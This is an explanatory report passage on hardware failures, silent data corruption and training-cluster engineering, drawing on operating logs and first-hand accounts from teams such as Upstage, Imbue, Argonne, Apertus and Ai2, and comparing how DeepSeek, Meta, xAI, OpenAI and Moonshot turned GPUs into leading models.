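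Amazon began monitoring nodes during training and giving suspect ones a longer test of one to two hours. On thousands of GPUs, the average time between failures rose from 6.6 to 16.7 hours and MFU rose from 5% to 17%. An MFU of 5% is so low that the cluster probably had unusually serious problems. ByteDance already checked its machines and had spare network capacity, which may be why it found so few slow machines.

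A few bad machines can bring a large job almost to a halt. *ARGUS* (2026) reports a job on about 4,000 GPUs in which a few slow nodes raised the time per step from 4 seconds to more than 200. Training returned to normal speed once the operators removed them.

### Silent data corruption

Faulty hardware sometimes produces a wrong number without any error message. In data-parallel training, the gradient exchange can spread that number to every copy of the model within one step, which makes the source hard to find.

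*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected such events to affect training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to them during 54 days of Llama 3 training. The 37 numerical interruptions on 32,000 GPUs amount to about one every two days, but that category also includes calculations that produced an invalid value (NaN, or "not a number").

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied the effects of corruption by introducing faults while training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused invalid values or short loss spikes, and others permanently changed the parameters. Repeating the latest step when the gradients looked suspicious limited the damage. Google uses a similar method on a much larger scale, repeating any suspicious step exactly and comparing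 the results from each chip to find the faulty chip.

Current tools miss many cases of corruption. ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of cases. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector that runs during training. On two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, it caught 63% and 71% of the faults introduced. It found most of the large faults but fewer than half of those that changed only ten numbers. Operators' logs include only the cases that someone noticed, so they probably understate how common corruption is. Kokolis and colleagues say that users of Meta's research clusters rarely complained about it, which could mean that it was rare or that it went unnoticed.

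### Newly introduced hardware

All these companies had years of experience with their chips or similar ones. Microsoft's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of up to 2,144 newly introduced AI chips, whose maker it doesn't name. At first, the cluster had just over 1,600 chips and 5.5 disruptions a day, or one every 290 chip-days, about seven times the rate for Llama 3. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before training had begun, which suggested that some nodes were faulty before the jobs started.

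Microsoft's team began testing nodes before giving them to a job, and automated the detection of faults and the restarts.

| | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest large job without a failure | 24 hours | 80 hours |
| Average time to resume a job | 2.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Hardware failures handled without a person | 43% | 98% |
| Share of total chip time in effective use | 12% | 94% |

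The last row makes the improvement in reliability look larger than it was. In March, 86% of the chip time was available but jobs used very little of it, so much of the gain came from running jobs on chips that had been idle.

New chips also made it harder to tell a hardware or software fault from a bad training recipe. One bug in the attention code took four days to diagnose. A poor choice of starting values took 14 days to diagnose and wasted 15 days of training. The second problem didn't occur in smaller models, so small tests would have missed it.

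*SIGMA* also reports "only one stability incident" in a 75-day training run on 2,048 chips. The term "stability incident" refers to a problem with learning, and the paper counts hardware failures separately. If the run never went longer than the 80-hour record without stopping, failures or other stops must have interrupted it more than 20 times.

### What operators count, and who publishes

Operators define failure in different ways. Kokolis and colleagues count a failure only if a node stopped responding or if a job failed around the time a check found a serious fault. Another 24% of jobs on RSC-1 ended with an error, but many of those errors came from users' own programs. ByteDance's count includes full disks and servers that ran out of ordinary memory. Better monitoring can also make a cluster look less reliable. When Meta added new health checks, its recorded failure rate tended to rise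 because the checks found faults that had probably been there before.

The share of failures that require repairs varies too. *Leto* (2026) compares ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware solved 22.7% of failures, with a study on 256 GPUs, where it solved 73%. A log that counted only broken hardware would omit most of the failures in the second study. Effective training time is also hard to compare because studies measure it differently. Kokolis and colleagues subtract the time a job spends waiting in a queue, whereas Meta's 44% does not account for work repeated after a failure. A difference of a few percentage points between two companies is therefore weak evidence of which has the better engineers.

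These logs are also strongly skewed toward success, because most come from papers that present a successful solution, and an operator that gave up on a large job has little reason to publish its records. ByteDance's 97% is evidence of what a skilled team can achieve, and most teams probably do worse. The figures from before the improvements, such as Microsoft's 2.5-hour recoveries, may be closer to what a new team should expect. But those also come from large companies with many engineers, and none of the logs show how a less experienced team would have done on the same machines.

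### Will failures limit the size of training jobs?

*Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a cluster could grow to about 70 million GPUs before failures came as often as checkpoints could be saved. The estimate uses Llama 3's rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and assumes that saving a checkpoint takes 2.5 seconds. If GPUs kept copies of one another's data in memory, saving would take 0.32 seconds and the limit would rise to about 560 million GPUs.

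The formula includes the time spent saving and the work repeated after a failure, but not the restart. Epoch AI mentions restarts as a third source of lost time and estimates that loading a checkpoint could take about 5 minutes. Meta's 44% includes only the restart. The table keeps Epoch AI's failure rate and compares Epoch AI's losses with those from different recovery times. The 3-minute stall is Meta's figure for its new method, and 30 seconds is an example of the "tens of seconds" that Google reports.

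| GPUs | Time between failures | Saving and repeated work | 10-minute restart | 3-minute stall | 30-second stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 2% | 5% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5% | 33% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 million | 3 minutes | 17% | no progress | no progress | 17% |

ByteDance's results support Epoch AI's argument about saving checkpoints. ByteDance has since saved one at every step on 16,384 GPUs and lost less than 1% of its training speed. But if each restart took 10 minutes, a job would stop making progress at about 300,000 GPUs, far below 70 million. Meta's new method would fail at about a million GPUs unless Meta shortened the stalls further. With recovery as fast as Google's, a million GPUs could still do useful work.

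Failures are therefore unlikely to set a fixed limit on the size of a training job, but they limit how large a job a team can run with ordinary restarts. Beyond about 100,000 GPUs, buying more chips adds little unless the team can keep most of them training while a few are under repair.

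## First-hand accounts from small and mid-size teams

Most of the logs in the previous section come from companies that run very large clusters every day. Smaller teams have also described their runs, often candidly, and their reports show what the work is like the first or second time.

The best-known early example, though, comes from a large company, Meta. In 2022 it published its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that took two months to train on 992 A100s. *OPT* (2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. For a manual restart, engineers paused the job, ran tests to find the bad servers, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced over 100 servers in a job that used 124 at a time. When the loss shot up, they resumed from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate.

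### Solar Open on 480 GPUs

Upstage, a Korean AI company, trained Solar Open in the second half of 2025 as part of a government programme to build Korean models. Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion per token. Upstage had 480 B200 GPUs and about three months to train on 20 trillion tokens, and it chose the model's size to fit those constraints, according to its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). SK Telecom operated the cluster's cloud service, Lablup supplied the job-scheduling software, NVIDIA supplied the GPUs and VAST Data supplied the storage. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* describes the same cluster from the operators' side.

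The first version of Upstage's training code processed 4,000 tokens a second on each B200 (the figures fit the schedule only if they are per GPU). At that speed, training would have taken 119 days even with no interruptions. Upstage eventually reached 7,200 tokens a second, which brought that figure down to 66 days.

Part of the problem was the number of nodes. With sharded data parallelism, each GPU processed 5,500 tokens a second on 16 nodes but only 4,267 on 60, a loss of 22%. Upstage then divided the cluster into six groups of ten nodes, each with a complete copy of the model. The GPUs gathered parameters only from their own group, and the groups exchanged only gradients. This raised the speed on 60 nodes to 5,400 tokens a second per GPU.

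Other gains came from fixing small faults in the code. The router, which picks the experts for each token, switched to 32-bit numbers for one calculation and never switched back, which slowed the calculations that followed. Correcting this made training 13.7% faster. Another part of the code rearranged data for expert parallelism, which the job didn't use, and skipping that step made training 14.5% faster. The B200 was so new that Upstage had to patch some of the standard software to make it run properly.

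The worst fault delayed the start of training. Tests on two to four nodes showed no major problem, but on 60 nodes the job took more than 8 hours to load its data, which wasted over 3,800 GPU-hours per start. The program's logs showed only that loading was slow, and each node's connection to the storage system looked normal. The five organisations found the cause by putting all their measurements on one timeline. Upstage's program was supposed to read long stretches of data in order, but the storage system was receiving small, scattered requests from all 60 nodes at once, which overwhelmed the part that keeps track of files. After Upstage changed the program so that each process opened only the files it needed, and the partners adjusted the storage system, loading took about 8 minutes.

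Lablup concludes that no single team could have found the cause alone. That may be too strong, because Upstage's report credits the whole improvement to the change in its own program, and Lablup makes the software the partners used to monitor the cluster.

Over 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, or one every 56 hours. That is about twice as often as Llama 3's failure rate predicts for 480 GPUs, although the count includes some runs that operators stopped themselves. Each stop lost about an hour of work done since the last checkpoint. When people restarted the job by hand, the median stop lasted 3.3 hours and the longest lasted 53, because some failures happened at night or on weekends. Losing an hour of work and 3.3 hours of downtime for every 56 hours of training wastes about 7% of the time. The earlier estimate for 512 GPUs was only 1.2% because it used a restart time of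 5 minutes.

Lablup's software could also retry a failed job automatically, about every ten minutes. This restarted training in 4 of 12 cases, after a median stop of 1.9 hours. In one of the other cases, it failed 30 times in a row. Another time, engineers had replaced faulty hardware but not renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired nodes couldn't rejoin the cluster and the retries failed for hours. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a median recovery time of 9.7 minutes across 103 recoveries on 6,144 GPUs. Even so, only 77% of that run's 21.9 days produced progress that wasn't lost, partly because the cluster spent 1.7 days on other work.

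Three nodes account for over half of this cluster's exclusions, mainly because operators excluded them on purpose. When operators suspected that a node was slowing the job down, they gave it a small job of its own so that the scheduler would pass over it. They had no record of the time per step, so they could only spot slow nodes by comparing whole sessions. The exclusions therefore reflect the operators' judgement as well as broken hardware. Setting aside three suspect nodes also used up the cluster's three spares, so a single failure then left 59 nodes for a job that needed 60.

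The model still matched GLM-4.5-Base, a Chinese model of similar size, on three standard tests with less training data. GLM-4.5-Base was trained on 23 trillion tokens, and Upstage's model matched it after about 11 trillion on the English versions of the tests and 18 trillion on the Korean versions. Upstage attributes this mainly to its training data. It has since built a successor with 250 billion parameters. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a test of Korean office work the new model scores about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more than six times as large.

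### Imbue's 4,088 GPUs

*From bare metal to a 70B model*, first published in 2024 by the US start-up Imbue, describes how, within a few months, a small team prepared a cluster of 511 machines with 4,088 H100s and then trained a 70-billion-parameter model.

About 10% of the machines didn't boot at first, mostly because of physical faults such as wrongly connected cables and broken power supplies. In about a quarter of the machines, someone had to unplug and reconnect internal cables before the GPUs could communicate at full speed. The top layer of the network had the wrong design, so the 320 switches formed eight separate networks instead of one. After technicians rewired it, almost every switch port reported overheating, because gaps in the racks let hot air flow back to the front.

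Many network links worked while idle and failed under load. To find them, Imbue wrote a program that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. Most ports reached more than 97% of their theoretical capacity, and some switches crashed. Imbue disabled or repaired every port that failed the test. Until then, the team had trained on groups of 100 to 200 machines chosen largely by trial and error.

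Imbue's rule of thumb for new hardware is that about 3% of machines break every week. On this cluster that means 15 machines a week, or one failure per 1,900 GPU-days, close to the rate for Llama 3. The same few machines kept failing, so Imbue built up a set of machines it knew to be reliable and kept 10% to 20% more than each job needed.

Slow training was often harder to diagnose than a crash. Imbue learned to guess the cause from the way MFU changed over time.

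| What happened to MFU | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| Below a tenth of the expected level from the start | Faulty network hardware, such as a dead switch |
| About 30% of the expected level from the start | One machine whose GPUs couldn't exchange data directly with the network cards |
| 60–80% of the expected level from the start | Faulty network links or a slowed-down processor |
| Slow decline that a restart reversed | Automatic clearing of unused memory |
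| Good start, then drops to 70% every 15 seconds | Overheating or power supply problems |

Imbue fixed the slow decline, which ByteDance also found on its own clusters, by making all the machines clear their memory at the same time. Other faults took a long time just to reproduce. One test for random communication stalls took 12 to 24 hours, so Imbue usually ran it only on new or suspect machines.

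Imbue says the finished model did better on reasoning tasks than GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, when GPT-4o was given no examples. This suggests a capable small team can learn to run a mid-size cluster in months rather than years. But Imbue had a lot of help from Dell, NVIDIA and the cloud company Voltage Park, and it knew the cluster unusually well because it set up the machines itself.

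### AuroraGPT on a public supercomputer

Argonne's AuroraGPT team trained its 2-billion-parameter model on 7.8 trillion tokens using 3,072 Intel GPUs. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes that run and the later ones, in which the team moved to new training software.

On a public supercomputer, a job gets a set of nodes for a limited time. If one node is bad, the job may crash or hang and waste the rest of that time. Bad nodes killed at least five of the team's jobs within two weeks. The team now requests about 2% more nodes than it needs, for example 522 for a job on 512, so that a script can replace a bad node and restart training.

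The team needed another solution for hangs, because the communication software for Intel's chips did not enforce the time limit that should have ended a stuck job. They wrote a program that restarts a job when it has produced no new output for a set time. In May 2026 a job stopped producing output at step 37 without any error message. After 30 minutes the program stopped the job, replaced one node more or less at random, and restarted the job within seconds. The job then ran for 21 minutes, until its time on the machine ran out.

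A more serious fault didn't stop the job. To save memory, the new software stored the main copy of the parameters as 16-bit numbers. Some of the parameters are scaling factors that start at exactly 1. Each update should have changed them by about 0.000016, but the next number above 1 in this format is about 1.008, so every update rounded back to 1. The factors didn't change for more than 17,000 steps. Most other parameters are much closer to zero, where the format is more precise, so they kept changing and the loss looked reasonable. The team noticed the problem because the model's score on a school science test had stayed near random guessing. After the team switched the main copy to 32 bits, a 20-billion-parameter model's score on the same test rose from 27% to 44% within 800 steps.

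Most training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters to avoid this problem. The team still didn't notice it for thousands of steps because they were watching the loss. Foreman and colleagues now recommend testing the model's abilities regularly during training.

Another fault affected only the log. After an update in April 2026, the software reported one twelfth of the true loss when a job used tensor parallelism. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over 256,128 tokens has a loss of about 12.5, but the log showed 1.07. The team noticed immediately because it runs a 50-step test after every software update and compares the result with a known one.

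### Two Apertus campaigns on the same machine

Apertus is a family of open models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The team trained its first models in 2025 on Alps, which *Apertus* (2025) places among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and trained a second generation in 2026. The two campaigns show how much of its experience a team can reuse.

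*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the first campaign. The main run trained a 70-billion-parameter model in about three months, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once and over 6 million GPU-hours in total. The core of the campaign, including preparation and later training stages, took about eight months. At first, training speed varied a lot and the job restarted frequently, mainly because of the storage system and a driver problem.

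Many of the faults had little to do with AI. A bug in the Linux operating system kept crashing nodes during long jobs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had approved for Alps didn't include the fix, so engineers built a workaround into NVIDIA's driver. Alps's GPUs share memory with the ordinary processors, and the operating system sometimes filled GPU memory with cached files until the training job ran out of memory. A defect in an NVIDIA compiler occasionally crashed a job as it started. This became more likely as jobs used more GPUs, and large jobs almost never started.

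The storage problems returned when the team moved on to training a model with 8 billion parameters. This run used fewer nodes but processed text faster, so it read data faster. The number of GPUs therefore doesn't fully determine how much strain a job puts on storage.

The centre's engineers had outside help in solving these problems. Of the 23 people who wrote the account, three work for HPE, which built Alps, and one works for NVIDIA. HPE helped trace a slowdown in large exchanges to control messages that were stuck behind other traffic.

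For the second generation, the team continued training both models on text, images and audio, using 1,024 GPUs for the small one and 2,048 for the large one. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors. At 256 nodes, speed fell about tenfold whenever the job resumed from a checkpoint. The engineers had seen a similar problem in the first campaign, which helped them trace this one to a limit in the network software. A correction HPE had made to a network protocol during the first campaign prevented another collapse in speed on larger jobs.

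Other problems were new or came back in a different form. During the first campaign, traffic from a web crawl had looked like an attack to outside internet providers, and CSCS had tightened its rules. While the team was collecting images for the second campaign, providers blocked an internet address that CSCS shared with other projects, and the team paused the downloads. Engineers had sped up training in the first campaign by changing how they split the layers into blocks for pipeline parallelism. When the second campaign moved on to longer texts, splitting each GPU's layers into several blocks halved the speed, so they stopped doing it.

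The team also threw away its first attempt at training the smaller model. It had doubled the learning rate because that worked better in small tests, but the higher rate failed in the real run. It had also accidentally left out much of the best English text, mathematics and code, because the files were scattered across people's personal directories and the program that started the job found only some of them. The test results did not recover, even though the loss eventually did. The repeated first stage took 44 hours. If the failed attempt lasted as long, it wasted about 45,000 GPU-hours.

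For the larger model, the team took a saved copy from the first campaign and continued training it on the old data to compare learning rates. Doubling the rate worked in this test. The test needed tens of billions of tokens on the full-size model, so only a team with a cluster could run it.

Restarts and waiting still took up a lot of time. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged about 30% fewer tokens per hour over its whole run than during steady training. Its longest stage took 65 separate jobs, averaging about 7 hours each. Failures caused only some of the interruptions. For two weeks, another project needed the whole supercomputer, so Apertus could train only at night and on weekends.

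The new models beat their predecessors on nearly every test, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail models whose developers release only the parameters. The larger model's training also ended earlier than planned because its nodes were needed for the next campaign.

### Olmo 3 at an experienced laboratory

Ai2 had trained several generations of models before Olmo 3 and had its own cluster of 1,024 H100s for the project. Its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that this would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. In Ai2's tests, the model was the best fully open model of its size.

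The reported delays came after pre-training. In one stage before reinforcement learning, a set of runs that should have taken 18 hours took several days because the cluster was unstable. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, the final runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems. These stages use newer software, and reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and training on them, so experience with pre-training prepares a team for only part of the work.

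Running the clusters also takes staff. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, describes a separate infrastructure team that supports about 150 researchers. Researchers could protect their jobs from interruption, even on machines that needed repair, so on-call engineers spent most of their support time negotiating when they could shut these jobs down. Ai2 has since replaced the system that assigned the GPUs.

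### Who writes these accounts

All these teams finished at least one model. Their reports, like the operating logs, largely omit abandoned jobs, so they can't be used to work out a success rate. Even the account of the discarded Apertus run comes from a report on the finished models.

The teams were also unusually capable or well supported. Upstage had four partner organisations, Apertus had a national supercomputing centre, and Imbue could call on the companies that made its hardware. A university group renting the same number of GPUs probably wouldn't have an engineer from the network's manufacturer to help it. But several teams made training harder by using very new chips or sharing a machine with other users. A team that rents well-tested GPUs and uses standard software might have an easier time.

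The accounts rarely include staff hours or how long each fault took to find, so it's hard to tell whether a problem took one engineer an afternoon or ten people a month, or whether a more experienced team would have solved it faster. The accounts are therefore better evidence of what goes wrong than of how scarce the necessary skill is.

### Problems that small tests missed

Several of these faults were absent, rare or harmless on a few nodes.

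| Problem | Smaller job | Larger job |
|---|---|---|
| Slow exchange between nodes (Solar Open) | 5,500 tokens per second per GPU on 16 nodes | 4,267 on 60 nodes |
| Slow data loading (Solar Open) | No major problem on 2–4 nodes | Over 8 hours on 60 nodes |
| Two programs choosing the same network port (Apertus) | 0.6% chance | 78% chance on 256 nodes |
| Compiler crash at the start (Apertus) | Occasional | Almost every time |
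| Copying the software to all nodes (AuroraGPT) | 70 seconds on 8 nodes | 12.5 minutes on 4,096 nodes |

The port problem shows how a rare fault becomes a common one. During reinforcement learning, Apertus used software that ran several programs on each node and let each pick a port, a numbered channel for messages, at random. If two programs on the same node picked the same port, the job failed. With a 0.6% chance of this on each node, the chance of at least one clash on 256 nodes is

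$$1 - 0.994^{256} \approx 79\%$$

which is almost exactly what Coles and colleagues report. A developer testing on one node would see the fault about once in 170 attempts and could easily put it down to bad luck.

Slow loading, by contrast, happens because the nodes share one storage system. Even if each node reads at a normal rate, their combined reads can exceed what the system can deliver. The same reinforcement-learning software originally loaded the 150 GB Apertus model separately for every GPU, so a job on thousands of GPUs requested the same files thousands of times. CSCS changed the software to read the model once and pass it on over the faster network between the nodes.

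These faults appeared on anywhere from 60 to several thousand nodes, so a team can't consider its set-up proven at any single size. A test on 16 nodes would have missed most of Solar Open's slowdown, and a test on 60 would often have missed the port clash, which has about a 30% chance of occurring at that size.

### What public advice covers

A new team can now find published answers to many of these problems. Upstage fixed the slowdown by using smaller sharding groups, which were already an option in the open software it used. Several of the accounts describe spare nodes, automatic restarts and tests of every node before a job starts, and Imbue has released most of its health checks. Later teams may never encounter some of the software faults, because newer versions of NVIDIA's compiler no longer crash at the start and PyTorch's developers have fixed several of the problems Upstage had with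 the B200.

But general advice doesn't always apply. Hugging Face's rule of thumb would not have predicted Upstage's slowdown, because the job used fewer than 512 GPUs. The tests by Fernandez and colleagues, in which GPUs began to lose speed beyond 128, would have predicted it, but their remedy, tensor parallelism, didn't help Upstage.

Each team still had to work out for itself how to arrange its storage, which versions of the network software worked together and which learning rate suited its model. Foreman and colleagues likewise conclude from their own experience that communication settings, the choice of which activations to recompute, and the balance between sharding and expert parallelism need tuning for each combination of model, hardware and software version. They expect other methods, such as spare nodes and a short test after each update, to work on any machine.

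New chips and software also have faults that nobody has documented yet. Upstage patched its software for the B200 in 2025, and several of those patches were unnecessary by the time its report appeared in January 2026.

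## Comparing organisations: when many GPUs did and did not yield a leading model

If know-how matters as well as chips, organisations with similar computing power should get different results, and a skilled team should sometimes match one with more chips. Comparing DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Moonshot provides a rough test of this.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours and that the model's test scores were close to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models at the time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, had thought a model this capable would need about 16,000 GPUs. Meta used that many for its largest Llama 3 model, which performed no better than V3.

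| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,048 H800s | 16,384 H100s |
| GPU-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | about 15 trillion tokens |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations per second per GPU | about 330 trillion | about 340 trillion |

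The last row, operations divided by GPU-hours, shows that DeepSeek's chips did useful arithmetic at almost the same speed as Meta's. Nearly all of the elevenfold difference in GPU-hours therefore came from DeepSeek's model needing fewer operations per token. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. It estimated an MFU of only about 23% for DeepSeek-V3, and noted that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took about twice as much computing but did clearly worse on tests. It mainly credits the design of DeepSeek's model, and possibly better data.

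However, DeepSeek could use that design only because its engineers found a way to train it at a reasonable speed. The model sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI calculates that if all this traffic crossed between nodes, the outward trip alone would take 11 days. With the return trip and the backward pass, communication could have taken longer than the 55 days of the whole run. DeepSeek reduced the delay in three ways:

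1. The software sends each token to at most four nodes. Inside each node, the token travels to its experts over links about three times as fast.
2. Tokens travel to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the traffic in that direction.
3. The pipeline takes in small pieces of the batch from both ends, and each GPU computes on one piece while it exchanges data for another.

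If the eight experts would otherwise have been on eight different nodes, the first two changes cut the 11 days to less than three.

DeepSeek also did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chip's speed. Its engineers found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up the results, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. They fixed this by moving the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 numbers. Before the main run, they tried the 8-bit method on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens each, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. During the full run, DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint because of a loss spike.

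### What DeepSeek's figures leave out

News reports often gave the cost of DeepSeek-V3 as $5.6 million. That figure assumes GPUs rent for $2 an hour and covers only the final training, not earlier research and experiments, as the technical report states. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, written by a researcher at Ai2, estimates that pre-training experiments took two to four times as much computing as the reported run. It counts 139 technical authors and puts DeepSeek's total costs closer to $500 million a year.

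DeepSeek also had many more GPUs than it used for V3. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimate that it had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s. It shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. Patel and colleagues also estimate $1.6 billion of spending on servers and a staff of about 150. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that this number of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major US developers had. According to The Decoder, he also thought that V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, though not nearly as low as people were suggesting. Amodei runs a competitor, but Epoch AI independently estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind.

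The replies don't undermine the figures for the final run, which Epoch AI finds plausible, but they do show that DeepSeek's team was already experienced. High-Flyer had experimented with thousands of GPUs before it bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, so the group had at least three years of experience with clusters, and DeepSeek's engineers had written their own training software. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that an experienced team can get a leading model out of a mid-size cluster, but much weaker evidence that a new team could. According to Interconnects, only three to five other laboratories had used such optimisations well, though reproducing them was not impossible.

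### Meta and Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta had more GPUs than DeepSeek and, judging by its operating logs, excellent engineers, but the models it trained haven't kept up.

In April 2025 Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models but only previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model. Outsiders can only guess at the reasons, but a failure to keep the cluster running seems unlikely, given Meta's record. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, the same Ai2 researcher inferred from the long gaps between Meta's releases that the company was still looking for a culture that would make the most of its staff and resources.

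Meta then hired heavily for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By late 2026 it was competitive again but still behind. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder model 44 points on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta because the score isn't for the top version, Muse Wonder Full. Even so, Meta is the clearest case of a company that had money, chips and cluster skills but didn't produce a leading model.

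### xAI and Colossus

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, shows how quickly a new company can enter the field with enough money. It was founded in 2023, opened its first Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and in February 2025 released Grok 3, which competed with the best models of the time. Patel and colleagues note that most large companies spread their GPUs over several sites and can commit only some of them to one job, while xAI had all of its GPUs in one place.

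This suggests that a team can compete without many years of experience with clusters. Know-how may still be important, because xAI could hire people who already had it. Several of its founders came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

xAI's models also seem to have needed a lot of computing for what they could do. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, though it gives no detailed estimate. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data centre in the world, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places in Artificial Analysis's ranking in mid-November 2026. Money and chips quickly brought xAI close to the leading companies, but they haven't been enough to put it in the lead.

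### OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5

OpenAI had already trained several generations of leading models when it began work on GPT-4.5, but the project was still very difficult. In a conversation OpenAI published in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked three employees how they had made the model. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing expert, quotes long passages of the conversation in his notes, *GPT 4.5*. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a machine-generated summary with further quotations.

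The project took about two years and, at times, hundreds of people. OpenAI wanted ten times as much computing as for GPT-4, more than any one of its clusters could supply, so it had to train across several. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said that the software used for GPT-4 couldn't have done this without changes. The team began planning a year before training and did several very large trial runs. It still started the final run with unresolved problems, and the new hardware failed often in the early stages. The estimated time to completion was at first as long as two years, but it fell to something achievable as the engineers fixed problems during the run.

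One of those problems was a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps. The team also had several other unexplained faults with seemingly unrelated symptoms, and its members voted on the most likely cause. The actual cause, which got the fewest votes, was a bug in a simple PyTorch function that adds up numbers, in a part of the code that most users never reach. Correcting it fixed all the faults. Tootoonchian said that it would have been easy to ignore such a rare crash, but that the team made a point of not giving up on it.

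When Altman asked how many people it would take to train GPT-4 again with what they now knew, OpenAI staff estimated about five to ten. If that is right, experience greatly reduces the number of people needed to repeat earlier work. But those people would be at OpenAI, with its software, its records and the lessons of a project that had needed hundreds of people. The estimate was also off-the-cuff, came from staff who had no reason to play down their progress, and concerned a model that was two years old.

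GPT-4.5 was not a success with customers, despite OpenAI's experience. Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's paper called it "not a frontier model" before the company removed the line a few hours later. The engineers had completed one of the most difficult training runs yet, but cheaper ways of improving models would soon produce better ones.

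### Moonshot and the shortage of chips

By contrast, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 came close to the leading US systems in July 2026 with comparatively limited computing resources, according to Yu (2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). Shen (2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*) reported that within days the company had to stop taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. By the end of July, it was looking for more of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to train a much larger successor, K4, according to Chen (2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

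Moonshot avoided US export restrictions by renting NVIDIA chips in other countries. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), people familiar with the matter called those chips decisive for K3. Since November 2026, a US rule has required a data centre outside the US to have an export licence for its American chips if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. If Moonshot lost all access to computing abroad, the time between its leading models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

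On 750 H100s, DeepSeek-V3's training would take about five months. A skilled team could therefore still train a model that was good by 2024 standards without exceeding the limit, but Moonshot wants to build something far larger. DeepSeek's chief executive had made the same complaint earlier, saying that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025).

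The forecast for Moonshot is plausible, although it comes from unnamed insiders and the company has an interest in showing that the rule would hurt it. Moonshot's engineers would be just as skilled without their overseas chips, so any resulting delay would be due to reduced access to chips rather than a lack of know-how.

### What else differed

These companies differed in much more than how well they ran their clusters, including in their training data. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek trained partly on the output of OpenAI's models, and Moonshot faces similar allegations about other US models. This practice, usually called distillation, can save a lot of computing. If the allegations are true, some of the Chinese companies' apparent engineering advantage came from their competitors' spending.

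Algorithms matter too, since DeepSeek's advantage over Llama 3 came mostly from the design of its model. Much of that design is independent of the cluster, but some of it isn't. DeepSeek chose the four-node limit, for instance, because the links between nodes were slow. Such choices make it hard to separate engineering from research. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that designing the model and the hardware set-up together can help smaller teams compete.

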